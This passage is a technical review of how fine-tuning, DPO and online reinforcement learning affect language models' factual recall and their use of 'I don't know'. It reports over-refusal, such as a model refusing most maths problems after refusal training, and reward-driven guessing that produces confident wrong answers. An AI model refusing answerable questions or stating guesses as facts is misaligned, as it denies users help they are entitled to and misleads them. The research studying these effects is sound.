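| SFT, all correct answers | 489,357 | 52.37% | +0.32 |
| DPO, small set | 96,737 | 57.37% | +3.90 |
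| DPO, full set | 743,333 | 58.29% | +4.97 |
| SFT, then DPO | 743,333 | 54.74% | +4.03 |
| SFT and DPO together | 743,333 | 57.16% | +4.09 |

DPO on the small set raised accuracy by 9 points, while SFT on five times as many examples raised it by 4. On Qwen2, SFT lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.27% to 55.43%. The rejected answers clearly help. They identify the model's actual errors, and they may also cancel some of the sampling noise. An answer sampled at a high temperature often has strange wording, which SFT trains the model to reproduce. In DPO, the rejected answer is likely to be at least as strange, so training may not favor the strange wording.

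Adding SFT to DPO didn't help. Other researchers had proposed such mixtures to stop DPO from concentrating on the rejected answers at the expense of the chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this problem is unlikely when a model trains on its own answers, because doing so requires little change to its distribution. However, the last three average changes differ by less than one point, and each comes from a single run.

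Zhang and colleagues also compared the trained models' hidden states with those of the much larger Qwen2-72B. For each prompt, they found the ten most similar prompts according to each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. DPO increased the overlap more than SFT did, which they interpret as a sign of better internal representations. The differences were a few hundredths at most, and the measure doesn't show whether better representations caused the higher accuracy.

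SFT on GPT-4's standard answers had larger effects. Baichuan1's accuracy on FactualBench rose to 55.86%, but its average change was −10.18. Qwen2 dropped to 50.38% on FactualBench, with an average change of −23.22. Much of this was a formatting failure. In HaluEval, a model answers yes or no to whether a given answer contains a hallucination, so blind guessing should score about 50%. After this training, Qwen2 scored 9.69% and Baichuan1 12.40%. The test counts any reply without a recognisable yes or no as wrong, and the models had probably stopped giving one.

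### Facts the model doesn't have

Standard answers also risk stating facts the model never stored. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and other researchers found that fine-tuning on correct but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, probably because the model learns to make claims about things it knows little about and then does the same on new questions. This could explain why a model's own answers make better SFT data, even if style plays no role.

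Experiments in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) help to separate the two explanations. The researchers used SFT to train three models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. The training texts came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. The researchers split both kinds of text into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, kept some of them, and had the same language model join them into new text. This removed most of the difference in style between the two sources. The table shows what share of the claims in Mistral-7B's biographies of new people were supported by Wikipedia.

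| Source of training text | Claims kept | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | All eligible | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia | Those a probe rated true | 66.9% |
| Mistral | A random selection | 53.4% |
| Mistral | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% |
| Mistral | Those a probe rated true | 76.6% |

Like the one in *Inside-Out*, the probe reads hidden states. It tends to keep claims that are familiar to the model. Using it on Wikipedia text still added 12 points, even though that text was assumed to be correct. A difference in style can't easily explain this gain, so unfamiliar facts seem to be a separate hazard.

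A model's own text was reliably better than Wikipedia only after filtering. With claims kept at random, it beat Wikipedia in six of the nine combinations of model and subject and lost in the other three. In PKUE, the grader does the filtering.

These percentages overstate how much the models learned, because the trained models wrote much less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 13, and it declined to write more than a quarter of them. The texts from random selection are similarly short, so comparing the trained models with each other is more informative than comparing them with the untrained one.

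Unfamiliar facts and style probably both contributed to Zhang and colleagues' results with standard answers. Baichuan1 became more accurate on FactualBench after SFT on these answers, so unfamiliar facts were probably not the main problem there. The loss of yes-or-no answers on HaluEval suggests that style had an effect.

### Standard answers without a difference in style

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the style problem by reducing each answer to a bare name after the question. The chosen name is the standard answer, and the rejected names are wrong answers that the model often gives to that type of question, such as "Rome" when asked for a capital. The paper combines DPO on these pairs with next-token training on the correct answers, which works like SFT. It applies both to base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants.

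| Model and question set | Before | DPO alone | Next-token training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.05% | 9.67% | 29.97% | 37.69% |
| Llama3-8B, PopQA | 23.66% | 15.68% | 13.40% | 50.16% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.65% | 33.84% | 37.42% | 46.20% |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 27.60% | 54.42% | 53.16% | 64.69% |

As the style explanation would predict, there was no fall like Baichuan1's to 5.40% on PopQA, where the two answers don't differ in style. But DPO alone did lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to chosen answers that start with a very low probability. For these pairs, DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability even further instead of raising the chosen answer's. For example, when asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10^−33.

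The lists of likely answers also suggest displacement. Before training, Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers included the right one for 31.6% of PopQA questions. After DPO alone, this fell to 18.1%, even though the chosen answer in every pair was right. On Wikidata it fell from 67.0% to 47.5% while accuracy rose, so DPO moved some right answers to the top while others dropped off the list. Adding next-token training to DPO raised the figure to 66.4% on PopQA and 79.0% on Wikidata.

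This helps to explain why an SFT term helped Liu and colleagues so much but did not help Zhang and colleagues. In PKUE, the chosen answer is one of eight that the model sampled, so the right club or year usually has a reasonable probability at the point where the model names it. The drawback is that PKUE discards the 7,155 questions that Qwen2 never got right. PretrainRL can train on such questions, but its answer key may be supplying facts that the model never had, so its higher accuracy is not a measure of better recall.

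## How "I don't know" is ranked

"I don't know" was probably the best reply Qwen2 could have given to many of the 7,155 questions it never got right. PKUE can't teach that reply, because its grader counts every refusal as incorrect. Zhang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a model should have the facts, since the questions come from widely read encyclopedia entries, and that the rule hardly affects the scores, since only about 1% of answers are evasive. The second reason is a weaker defence in training than in testing, because grades in training determine which answers become more probable.

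### What PKUE's pairs teach about refusing

Zhang and colleagues' diagram of the method shows three answers to the Marseille question: Marseille, AC Milan, and "Sorry, I don't know." The grader accepts only Marseille, so the trainer can pair Marseille with either of the other answers, but can't pair those two with each other. A refusal can therefore be the rejected answer in a pair, but never the preferred one.

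Training directly affects the model's answers to questions it sometimes gets right, where an attempt is often reasonable. The risk is that the model could also learn to commit to an answer when it has nothing to recall, because every chosen answer in PKUE asserts a fact and the model uses the same parameters for all questions.

This effect is probably small for Qwen2 on questions like those in FactualBench. If 1% of its sampled answers were refusals and about half of all its answers were incorrect, refusals would be the rejected answer in about 2% of the 85,041 pairs, or about 1,700. Training could also lower a 1% refusal rate by at most one percentage point. It could remove many more refusals on more obscure questions, where a model may refuse more often.

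Zhang and colleagues do not report refusal rates before or after training. For SimpleQA they give only accuracy, although that test grades refusals separately. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 2.29% to 5.92% after PKUE. Better recall or more guessing could explain the rise. If the model had refused half of the questions before training and none afterwards, getting about 7% of the newly attempted ones right would account for the whole gain. In that case, it would also have given wrong answers to nearly half of the test's questions after previously refusing them.

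### Why a guess beats a refusal

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns none. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and zero by refusing, so it should answer whenever *p* is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". PKUE's pairs don't use points, but they rank answers the same way, with correct answers at the top and everything else tied below them.

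A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The penalty should therefore be *t*/(1 − *t*) if the model is to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The table shows the expected score from answering. A refusal always scores zero.

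| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for a refusal. On such tests, a model that admits uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests reward guessing. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, as some school exams do. A model could then adjust to each threshold instead of guessing how cautious to be.

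### Placing refusals between right and wrong

PKUE leaves out the pair in which a refusal is preferred to a false statement. The obvious fix is to rank correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers.

| Eight answers to one question | Pairs under PKUE's order | Pairs with refusals in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 1 refusal, 4 wrong | 15 | 19 |
| 0 correct, 2 refusals, 6 wrong | 0 | 12 |
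| 0 correct, 0 refusals, 8 wrong | 0 | 0 |

The new order in the last row makes no difference for a model like Qwen2, which almost never refuses, unless the trainer supplies a refusal. Adding a refusal to each of the 7,155 questions and pairing it with all eight failed answers would give up to about 57,000 new pairs, two thirds as many as the main run used.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built pairs this way for Llama-2-7b-chat. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. For a known question, the chosen answer was one of the model's correct answers and the rejected one was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. For an unknown question, the fixed statement was chosen and a wrong answer was rejected.

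A fixed sentence has its own style, and a consistent style difference between chosen and rejected answers probably ruined Baichuan1. But here the same sentence is chosen for some questions and rejected for others. The model can't satisfy both kinds of pair by making the sentence more or less probable everywhere, so it has to tell the questions apart.

Before using DPO, Cheng and colleagues trained the model with SFT on half of the questions so that it would produce the refusal at all. They compared the result with SFT on all the questions and with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. By their definition, 45% of the test questions were known.

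| Method | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

DPO gave the best total and recovered the correct answers that SFT had lost. But the total depends on a strict definition of knowledge. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten earns full credit for refusing it, as if a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost more than nine. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the accuracy required to count a question as known, the SFT model gave more correct answers and refused less often.

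### Vague answers and refusals in InFact

A model penalized for errors can also avoid them by being vague. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it can answer "the United States" instead of naming Honolulu or the hospital. To discourage this, *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) sorts the correct answers to each question into levels, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j* points, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. If the hospital is at level 1, Honolulu at level 2 and the United States at level 3, they earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58 points.

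SFT first teaches the model to refuse where its own answer was wrong, and to give a more informative answer where its own was correct but vague. DPO then trains it on pairs of answers ranked by their points. Standard DPO uses only the order of the answers in each pair, so the size of the gap between 0.58 and 0.71 has no effect.

Cohen and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions and tested on others. They report precision, the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, and recall, here the share of all questions that it gets right. Dividing recall by precision gives the share attempted, which can be used to calculate the other figures. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper treats as answering every question before training.

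| Question set | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Refused after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 33% | 20% |
| PopQA | 38.5% | 61.5% | 35.9% | 45% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 71.1% | 21.5% | 65% | 13% |

Errors fell by more than half on all three sets. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of correct answers as minor, but on Natural Questions the model lost a quarter of them. Its refusals were still far from random. If it had refused 65% of the Natural Questions set at random, only about 10% of all its answers would have been correct.

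Prompting without training also produced much of this effect on TriviaQA. When Cohen and colleagues asked the untrained model to be informative and to refrain from answering if it didn't know, its precision rose from 53.5% to 64.2%, compared with 70.1% after training. Its recall was 46.1%, about one point lower than after training. The instruction was much less effective on Natural Questions, where precision was 46.4%, compared with 61.7% after training.

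### Three-level rewards in online training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the creators of SimpleQA) used a reward for online reinforcement learning that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They also trained models with a two-level reward that gives −1 for both refusals and wrong answers. PKUE uses the same order, so comparing the two rewards is the nearest available test of whether that order increases guessing.

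Both versions use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer. With two levels, both earn −1, so neither answer's probability changes, just as PKUE would form no pair from this question. With three levels, the average is −0.5 and the refusal scores above it, so training makes the refusal more probable.

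If a group also contains correct answers, its average is below zero only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A refusal earns zero, so it gains probability only when the model is wrong more often than right. This is the 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a penalty of one point.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets, two of which require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the closed-book averages over all four. R-Tuning is an SFT method that teaches the model to refuse questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts.

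| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-level reward | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-level reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 78.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-level reward | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
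| Qwen2.5-7B, three-level reward | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

The two-level reward eliminated nearly all refusals. Llama gained 4.6 points of correct answers and 10.2 points of wrong ones, so about two thirds of its former refusals turned into errors. The two-level reward never directly favoured a wrong answer over a refusal, so the tendency to answer must have spread from questions that the model sometimes got right. PKUE's pairs carry the same risk. The effect may be weaker in PKUE, because it makes one pass through fixed pairs and few of them contain a refusal, but the result makes it hard to assume that PKUE leaves refusals on unknown questions unchanged.

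A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for refusing. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, refusing for a reward of *r* is better than answering when the chance of being right is below (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents.

| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
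|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They prefer a reward of zero for "I don't know" because it gives the highest score, calculated as correct answers minus wrong ones. That score gives refusals no points. If each refusal counted for half a point, a reward of +0.5 would score higher than a reward of zero, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a false answer does, which can't be determined from this experiment.

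### Refusing what the model knows

Training that rewards refusals, especially SFT, can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Cheng and colleagues' SFT model refused about 43% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly in all ten attempts. Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its correct answers after R-Tuning. The unnecessary refusals can extend to tasks that have little to do with recall. After R-Tuning on CRAG with retrieved documents, Llama refused 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. With the three-level reward, it refused 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

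SFT shows the model when to refuse but doesn't rank a refusal below a correct answer. Preference pairs and three-level rewards can, which probably explains why models trained with them lose fewer correct answers. The refusals also have to be based on what the model being trained knows. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2 with SFT on labels made for Baichuan2, it refused about four fifths of the questions it knew the answers to.

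Labels from the right model can also go out of date as training improves its recall. Wei and colleagues tried adding a bonus for refusing questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. On CRAG with retrieved documents, wrong answers rose from 19.4% to 21.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.6% to 54.6%. They attribute this to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's abilities changed. Adding refusals for PKUE's 7,155 failed questions would have the same problem. Qwen2 has probably stored some of those facts, and the new pairs would train it to refuse instead of trying to recall them.

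Even the three-level reward reduced correct answers in the closed-book tests, by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 points for Qwen2.5 compared with the two-level reward. But it also reduced wrong answers, by 43 and 58 points respectively. That is a good exchange unless a correct answer is worth at least six or seven times as much as avoiding a wrong one, as it might be for someone who will check every answer anyway.

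### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis (2026) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of refusing. In September 2026, the company reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

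By the same measure, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 78% in Wei and colleagues' closed-book tests before training, 100% after training with the two-level reward, and 30% after training with the three-level reward. If Qwen2 refused 1% of the FactualBench questions, its rate on that test was about 98%. The question sets are too different to rank these models against OpenAI's.

A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate alone is not an achievement. GPT-6 Astra's improvement is more impressive because, according to Artificial Analysis, it did not reduce accuracy.

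## How much recall improves, and fixed pairs against online reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues applied PKUE to four models, and all four then answered more new short questions correctly. Training used 24,000 questions except where noted.

| Model | FactualBench before | FactualBench after | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56.27% | 58.81% | 3.44% | 3.81% |
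| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.01% | 58.52% | 3.68% | 3.98% |
| Baichuan1 | 48.24% | 57.37% | 2.20% | 2.66% |
| Baichuan1, full training set | 48.24% | 58.29% | 2.20% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.94% | 43.01% | 2.29% | 5.92% |

On FactualBench, Qwen2 gained about 88 of the 3,462 test questions. A gain that large would rarely happen by chance, and Qwen2.5 gained almost the same amount. On SimpleQA, Qwen2 gained only 16 of 4,326 questions, which could be luck.

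Llama answered 157 more SimpleQA questions correctly after PKUE, but most of that gain might come from fewer refusals. Yang and colleagues tested the untrained Llama on about half of SimpleQA with an instruction to answer with a single entity, which discourages refusals. It got 5.43% right, close to the 5.92% it reached after PKUE. The two groups' scores for the untrained Qwen2.5, 4.15% and 3.68%, are much closer than their scores for the untrained Llama. The graders and questions were not identical, but a firmer instruction may have helped Llama on SimpleQA almost as much as PKUE did. Part of Llama's nine-point gain on FactualBench could also come from fewer refusals.

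Training Baichuan1 on the full set closed about 10 points of its 24-point gap to the best-of-eight scores that motivated PKUE, but the share of the gap closed varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Before, one answer | After, one answer | Before, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.7% | 89.2% | 94% |
| Physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology | 50.2% | 61.7% | 84% |
| Biography | 27.4% | 38.3% | 51% |
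| Politics and law | 44.0% | 45.7% | 62% |
| Film and entertainment | 24.9% | 24.9% | 38% |

Film supplied 54,489 of the training questions and medicine 7,073, yet recall on film questions did not improve. Each subject has only 150 to 202 test questions, so the figure for any one subject is unreliable. In politics and law, for example, the run on 24,000 questions reached 51.4%, well above the full run. But the contrast between medicine and film is too large to dismiss. More training questions in a subject evidently don't help if the model has stored few of the facts, or stored them too weakly.

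More data in general has a modest effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Baichuan1's average improvement across six benchmarks grew roughly logarithmically with the number of preference pairs, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 96,737 pairs to 743,333, almost three doublings, raised the average improvement from 3.90 to 4.97 points, or about 0.36 points per doubling. The smaller set raised FactualBench accuracy by 9.13 points, and the larger set added another 0.92. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods closer to online learning might produce larger gains from the same questions.

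### Questions the model never got right

Zhang and colleagues grouped the 500 test questions by how many of Qwen2's eight answers to each were correct, then sampled answers again after training to see which questions the model answered better.

| Correct before training | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 160 | 0% | 3.44% |
| 1 of 8 | 38 | 12.5% | 17.84% |
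| 2 of 8 | 31 | 25% | 27.02% |
| 3 of 8 | 25 | 37.5% | 40.00% |
| 4 of 8 | 30 | 50% | 55.42% |
| 5 of 8 | 21 | 62.5% | 70.83% |
| 6 of 8 | 29 | 75% | 77.16% |
| 7 of 8 | 39 | 87.5% | 89.10% |
| 8 of 8 | 127 | 100% | 98.03% |

The group in the top row would probably have improved without any training, which weakens their claim that its 3.44% is evidence that PKUE helps the model find answers it previously missed. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and its next eight answers will still be right 10% of the time on average. Models tend to do better on a retest of questions chosen for unusually bad results, an effect known as regression to the mean.

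One can estimate the size of the effect from the table. Suppose one of the eight original answers to each question is set aside at random. The other seven are all wrong for the 160 questions with no correct answers and, on average, for one in eight of the 38 questions with one correct answer, or 4.75. So after seven wrong answers, the eighth was right in 4.75 of 164.75 cases, or 2.9%. The rate after eight wrong answers should be slightly lower, so the untrained model might have given up to 37 correct answers in another 1,280 attempts at the 160 questions. The trained model gave 44, and the difference is too small to credit to training.

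The same effect hides any improvement on questions that Qwen2 got right seven times in a row. By the same calculation, such a question had about a 96% chance of a correct eighth answer, so a fall from 100% to 98% is no sign of damage. Sampling the untrained model a second time would show whether training helped, because its new answers could be compared with the trained model's within each group.

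The average over all 500 questions doesn't have this problem, since nobody selected them by their results. It rose from 46.6% to 48.8%. With eight answers per question, resampling alone would usually move the average by less than a point, so the 2.2-point gain is probably real. It is also close to the 2.5-point gain on the full test.

### Online training on short questions

Yang and colleagues got much larger gains from online reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B separately on four question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with one entity, as concisely as possible, with no written reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. They had removed test questions about facts in the training set, so higher accuracy could not come from memorising the answers.

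They compared online training with three alternatives. SFT trained on the standard answers. Rejection fine-tuning had the current model answer each question five times, trained it on one correct answer per question, and repeated the cycle up to 15 times. DPO trained on fixed pairs. The last column of the table averages the gains over three models and three question sets, leaving out SimpleQA.

| Training | Fresh answers from the current model | Learns from wrong answers | Llama, Natural Questions | OLMo, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | Average gain in points |
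|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.15% | 22.79% | 21.42% | – |
| SFT | No | No | 29.45% | 25.39% | 23.67% | 2.7 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Yes | No | 36.70% | 25.33% | 27.03% | 4.3 |
| DPO | No | Yes | 30.48% | 23.06% | 22.94% | 1.0 |
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 46.39% | 36.91% | 34.12% | 10.1 |

The gains from online training were largest on Natural Questions, at 13 to 16 points, compared with 6 to 11 on TriviaQA and 5 to 8 on PopQA. On SimpleQA, Llama and Qwen2.5 got slightly worse and OLMo slightly better. Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 27%, which matches their figures only if SimpleQA is included. Without it, the average would be about 36%.

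Models trained with SFT quickly learned the training answers but improved little on new questions. Rejection fine-tuning was unstable, and Llama's accuracy collapsed after an early peak. Online training worked with both GRPO and the older PPO, and a model trained on one question set usually improved on the others too. Online training also helped larger models. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions, although it also graded the answers in that test. The trained 7B model almost matched the untrained 72B model.

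### Which fixed pairs lost

Yang and colleagues used a different kind of pair from PKUE, so their poor result for DPO does not necessarily contradict PKUE's. Their chosen answer was the dataset's standard answer, and their rejected answer was the most common wrong one among 16 samples from the model. Baichuan1 had collapsed when Zhang and colleagues trained it on a similar combination. Yang and colleagues' model did not collapse, because the answers were bare names, which leave less room for a difference in style, but the pairs still provided little training signal for what PKUE's pairs teach.

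The training curves support this reading. Under DPO, accuracy stayed almost flat even on the training questions, where it would have improved if the only problem were a failure to generalise. Perhaps the models initially gave many of the standard answers so little probability that DPO mostly made the wrong answers less likely, as Liu and colleagues found with similar pairs. The training steps may also have been too small. Either way, the experiment shows that these pairs taught the models very little, but it did not test pairs made from a model's own correct and incorrect answers.

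Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something closer to the missing comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, though on mathematics. They paired a random correct answer from Llama-3.1-8B with a random incorrect one, as PKUE does, and varied only how often they sampled new answers from the current model. They also tested GRPO.

| Training | New answers | Math500 | NuminaMath |
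|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 38.8% |

Training on fixed pairs produced more than half of the gain on Math500. Most of the rest came from refreshing the answers occasionally, and replacing DPO with GRPO added nothing. If recall behaves the same way, PKUE could keep its loss function and generate new pairs a few times during training. Its Qwen2 run lasted about 665 steps, so a refresh every 100 steps would require six new rounds of sampling and grading. Using every possible pair for a question, instead of one, made no substantial difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, so PKUE's eight pairs per question may be more than necessary.

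Fresh answers help only if the grades stay reliable as the model changes. In *CroCo* (2026), which scores answers with a separate reward model and no standard answers, offline DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. *CroCo* attributes this to online training, which kept exploiting the reward model's biases. A grader with a standard answer is harder to exploit.

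The gains from PKUE and online training can't be compared directly. PKUE added 2.5 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on FactualBench, and online training added 12.7 points to its score on Natural Questions, but the languages, prompts, starting scores and amount of sampling all differ. PKUE used 192,000 graded answers, while each of Yang and colleagues' runs on Natural Questions used about 400,000. Neither group trained one model both ways on the same factual questions.

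### Where the new correct answers come from

Yang and colleagues argue that online training moves probability to answers that the model had already stored. Much of their case depends on removing facts shared between the training and test questions. If the training questions contain nothing about a fact, training can't have taught it, so any improvement must come from better use of what the model already has, better guessing, or answers that suit the grader better.

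They then looked at test questions that each model got wrong with greedy decoding before training. For each question, they drew 128 samples from the untrained model and counted how many were correct. The *repair rate* is the share of these questions that the trained model answers correctly, again with greedy decoding.

| Correct samples out of 128 before training | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
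| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Training mostly fixed questions that the model already answered correctly in some samples. A correct answer that appeared in about a tenth of the samples became the model's top answer about half the time. In the last row, the model was right in most samples but wrong with greedy decoding. This can happen when correct answers are spread over several wordings and a wrong name is the most probable single answer. The grader may also have rejected a correct greedy answer.

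The first row doesn't prove that training recovered facts that sampling could never produce. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from all 128 samples 28% of the time. Some of the corrected answers may also be lucky guesses, because a model that changes a wrong name at random will sometimes pick the right one. It would help to know how many correct answers became wrong after training, since random changes would cause that too. The overall gain of 13 to 16 points rules out random changes as the main explanation for the full results, but not for this group.

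Yang and colleagues also counted how many test questions a model gets right at least once in *k* samples, for *k* from 1 to 256. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. At 256 samples, the gap was much smaller. Training therefore made correct answers that the untrained model could already produce far more likely to come first, and added few new ones.

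This pattern is weaker evidence that the model had stored the facts. A model that guesses uniformly among 200 names will hit the right one at least once in 256 tries about 72% of the time, so a good deal of the untrained model's score at 256 tries is luck. Scores with only a few tries are more informative, because guessing can't make a model right on the first attempt for so many more questions.

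Other training can narrow the range of answers even further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning project in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The higher first-attempt accuracy helps users who ask once, but developers who sample the trained model again for new preference pairs may find fewer questions with both right and wrong answers.

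### Training on the hardest questions

PKUE discards any question that the model gets wrong in all eight samples, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this loses valuable training data. They grouped the TriviaQA and Natural Questions training questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, cut the groups to equal size, and trained a separate model on each.

| Correct samples out of 128 | Share of the full gain recovered |
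|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3–64 combined | 100% |

Questions with no correct samples made up only about 18% of the data, yet training on them alone recovered most of the gain. Training on moderately hard questions alone did almost as well. Yang and colleagues sometimes describe the questions with no correct samples as driving 83% of the gain, which goes too far, because the three separate figures add up to 184% and so can't be shares of one total.

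Training can use these questions because the model attempts each one 40 times, five on each of eight passes. If the right answer has a 1% probability on each attempt, it has about a one-in-three chance of turning up at least once, even if training on other questions hasn't made it more likely. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily.

A right answer also has a larger effect when it is rare in its group. This version of GRPO divides the difference between each reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in five is right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four are right, each gets a weight of 0.5. Easy questions mostly produce groups in which every answer is right, and those groups have no effect.

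Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many rare successes reinforcement learning needs. They trained very small language models on a puzzle game in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player must switch to another. When the untrained model seldom switched, in nearly every run it learned to switch for either all nine of the game's rules or none. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning to switch, 35 gave 50%, and 80 gave 90%. Below that range, training made switching even rarer because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

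Suppose there are 1,800 hard factual questions, each with a 0.1% chance of a correct answer per attempt. Eight passes with groups of five give 14,400 groups, of which about 72 should contain a correct answer. Even questions the model almost never answers correctly can therefore supply dozens of successes, though the thresholds in the puzzle game change with the training settings and may not hold for recall. Improvement on untrained facts also has a parallel in the game. In one run, the model never tried the new tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to the tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

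Training on SimpleQA seems more likely to have failed because models of this size have not stored most of its facts than because rewards were sparse. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse rewards, since the models began with only 4–5% of answers correct, though they also suggest missing facts when they discuss transfer between question sets. But training worked well on the hard subsets of the other question sets, where the models began with even fewer correct answers. Models trained on other question sets, where rewards were plentiful, also failed to improve consistently on SimpleQA.

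### Recall or answer conventions

Training can also raise a score by teaching a model what kind of answer a dataset uses. The standard answer may be a year or a full date when a question asks when a book came out, and a town or a country when it asks where someone was born. A model that learns these conventions will do better on new questions without recalling any more facts.

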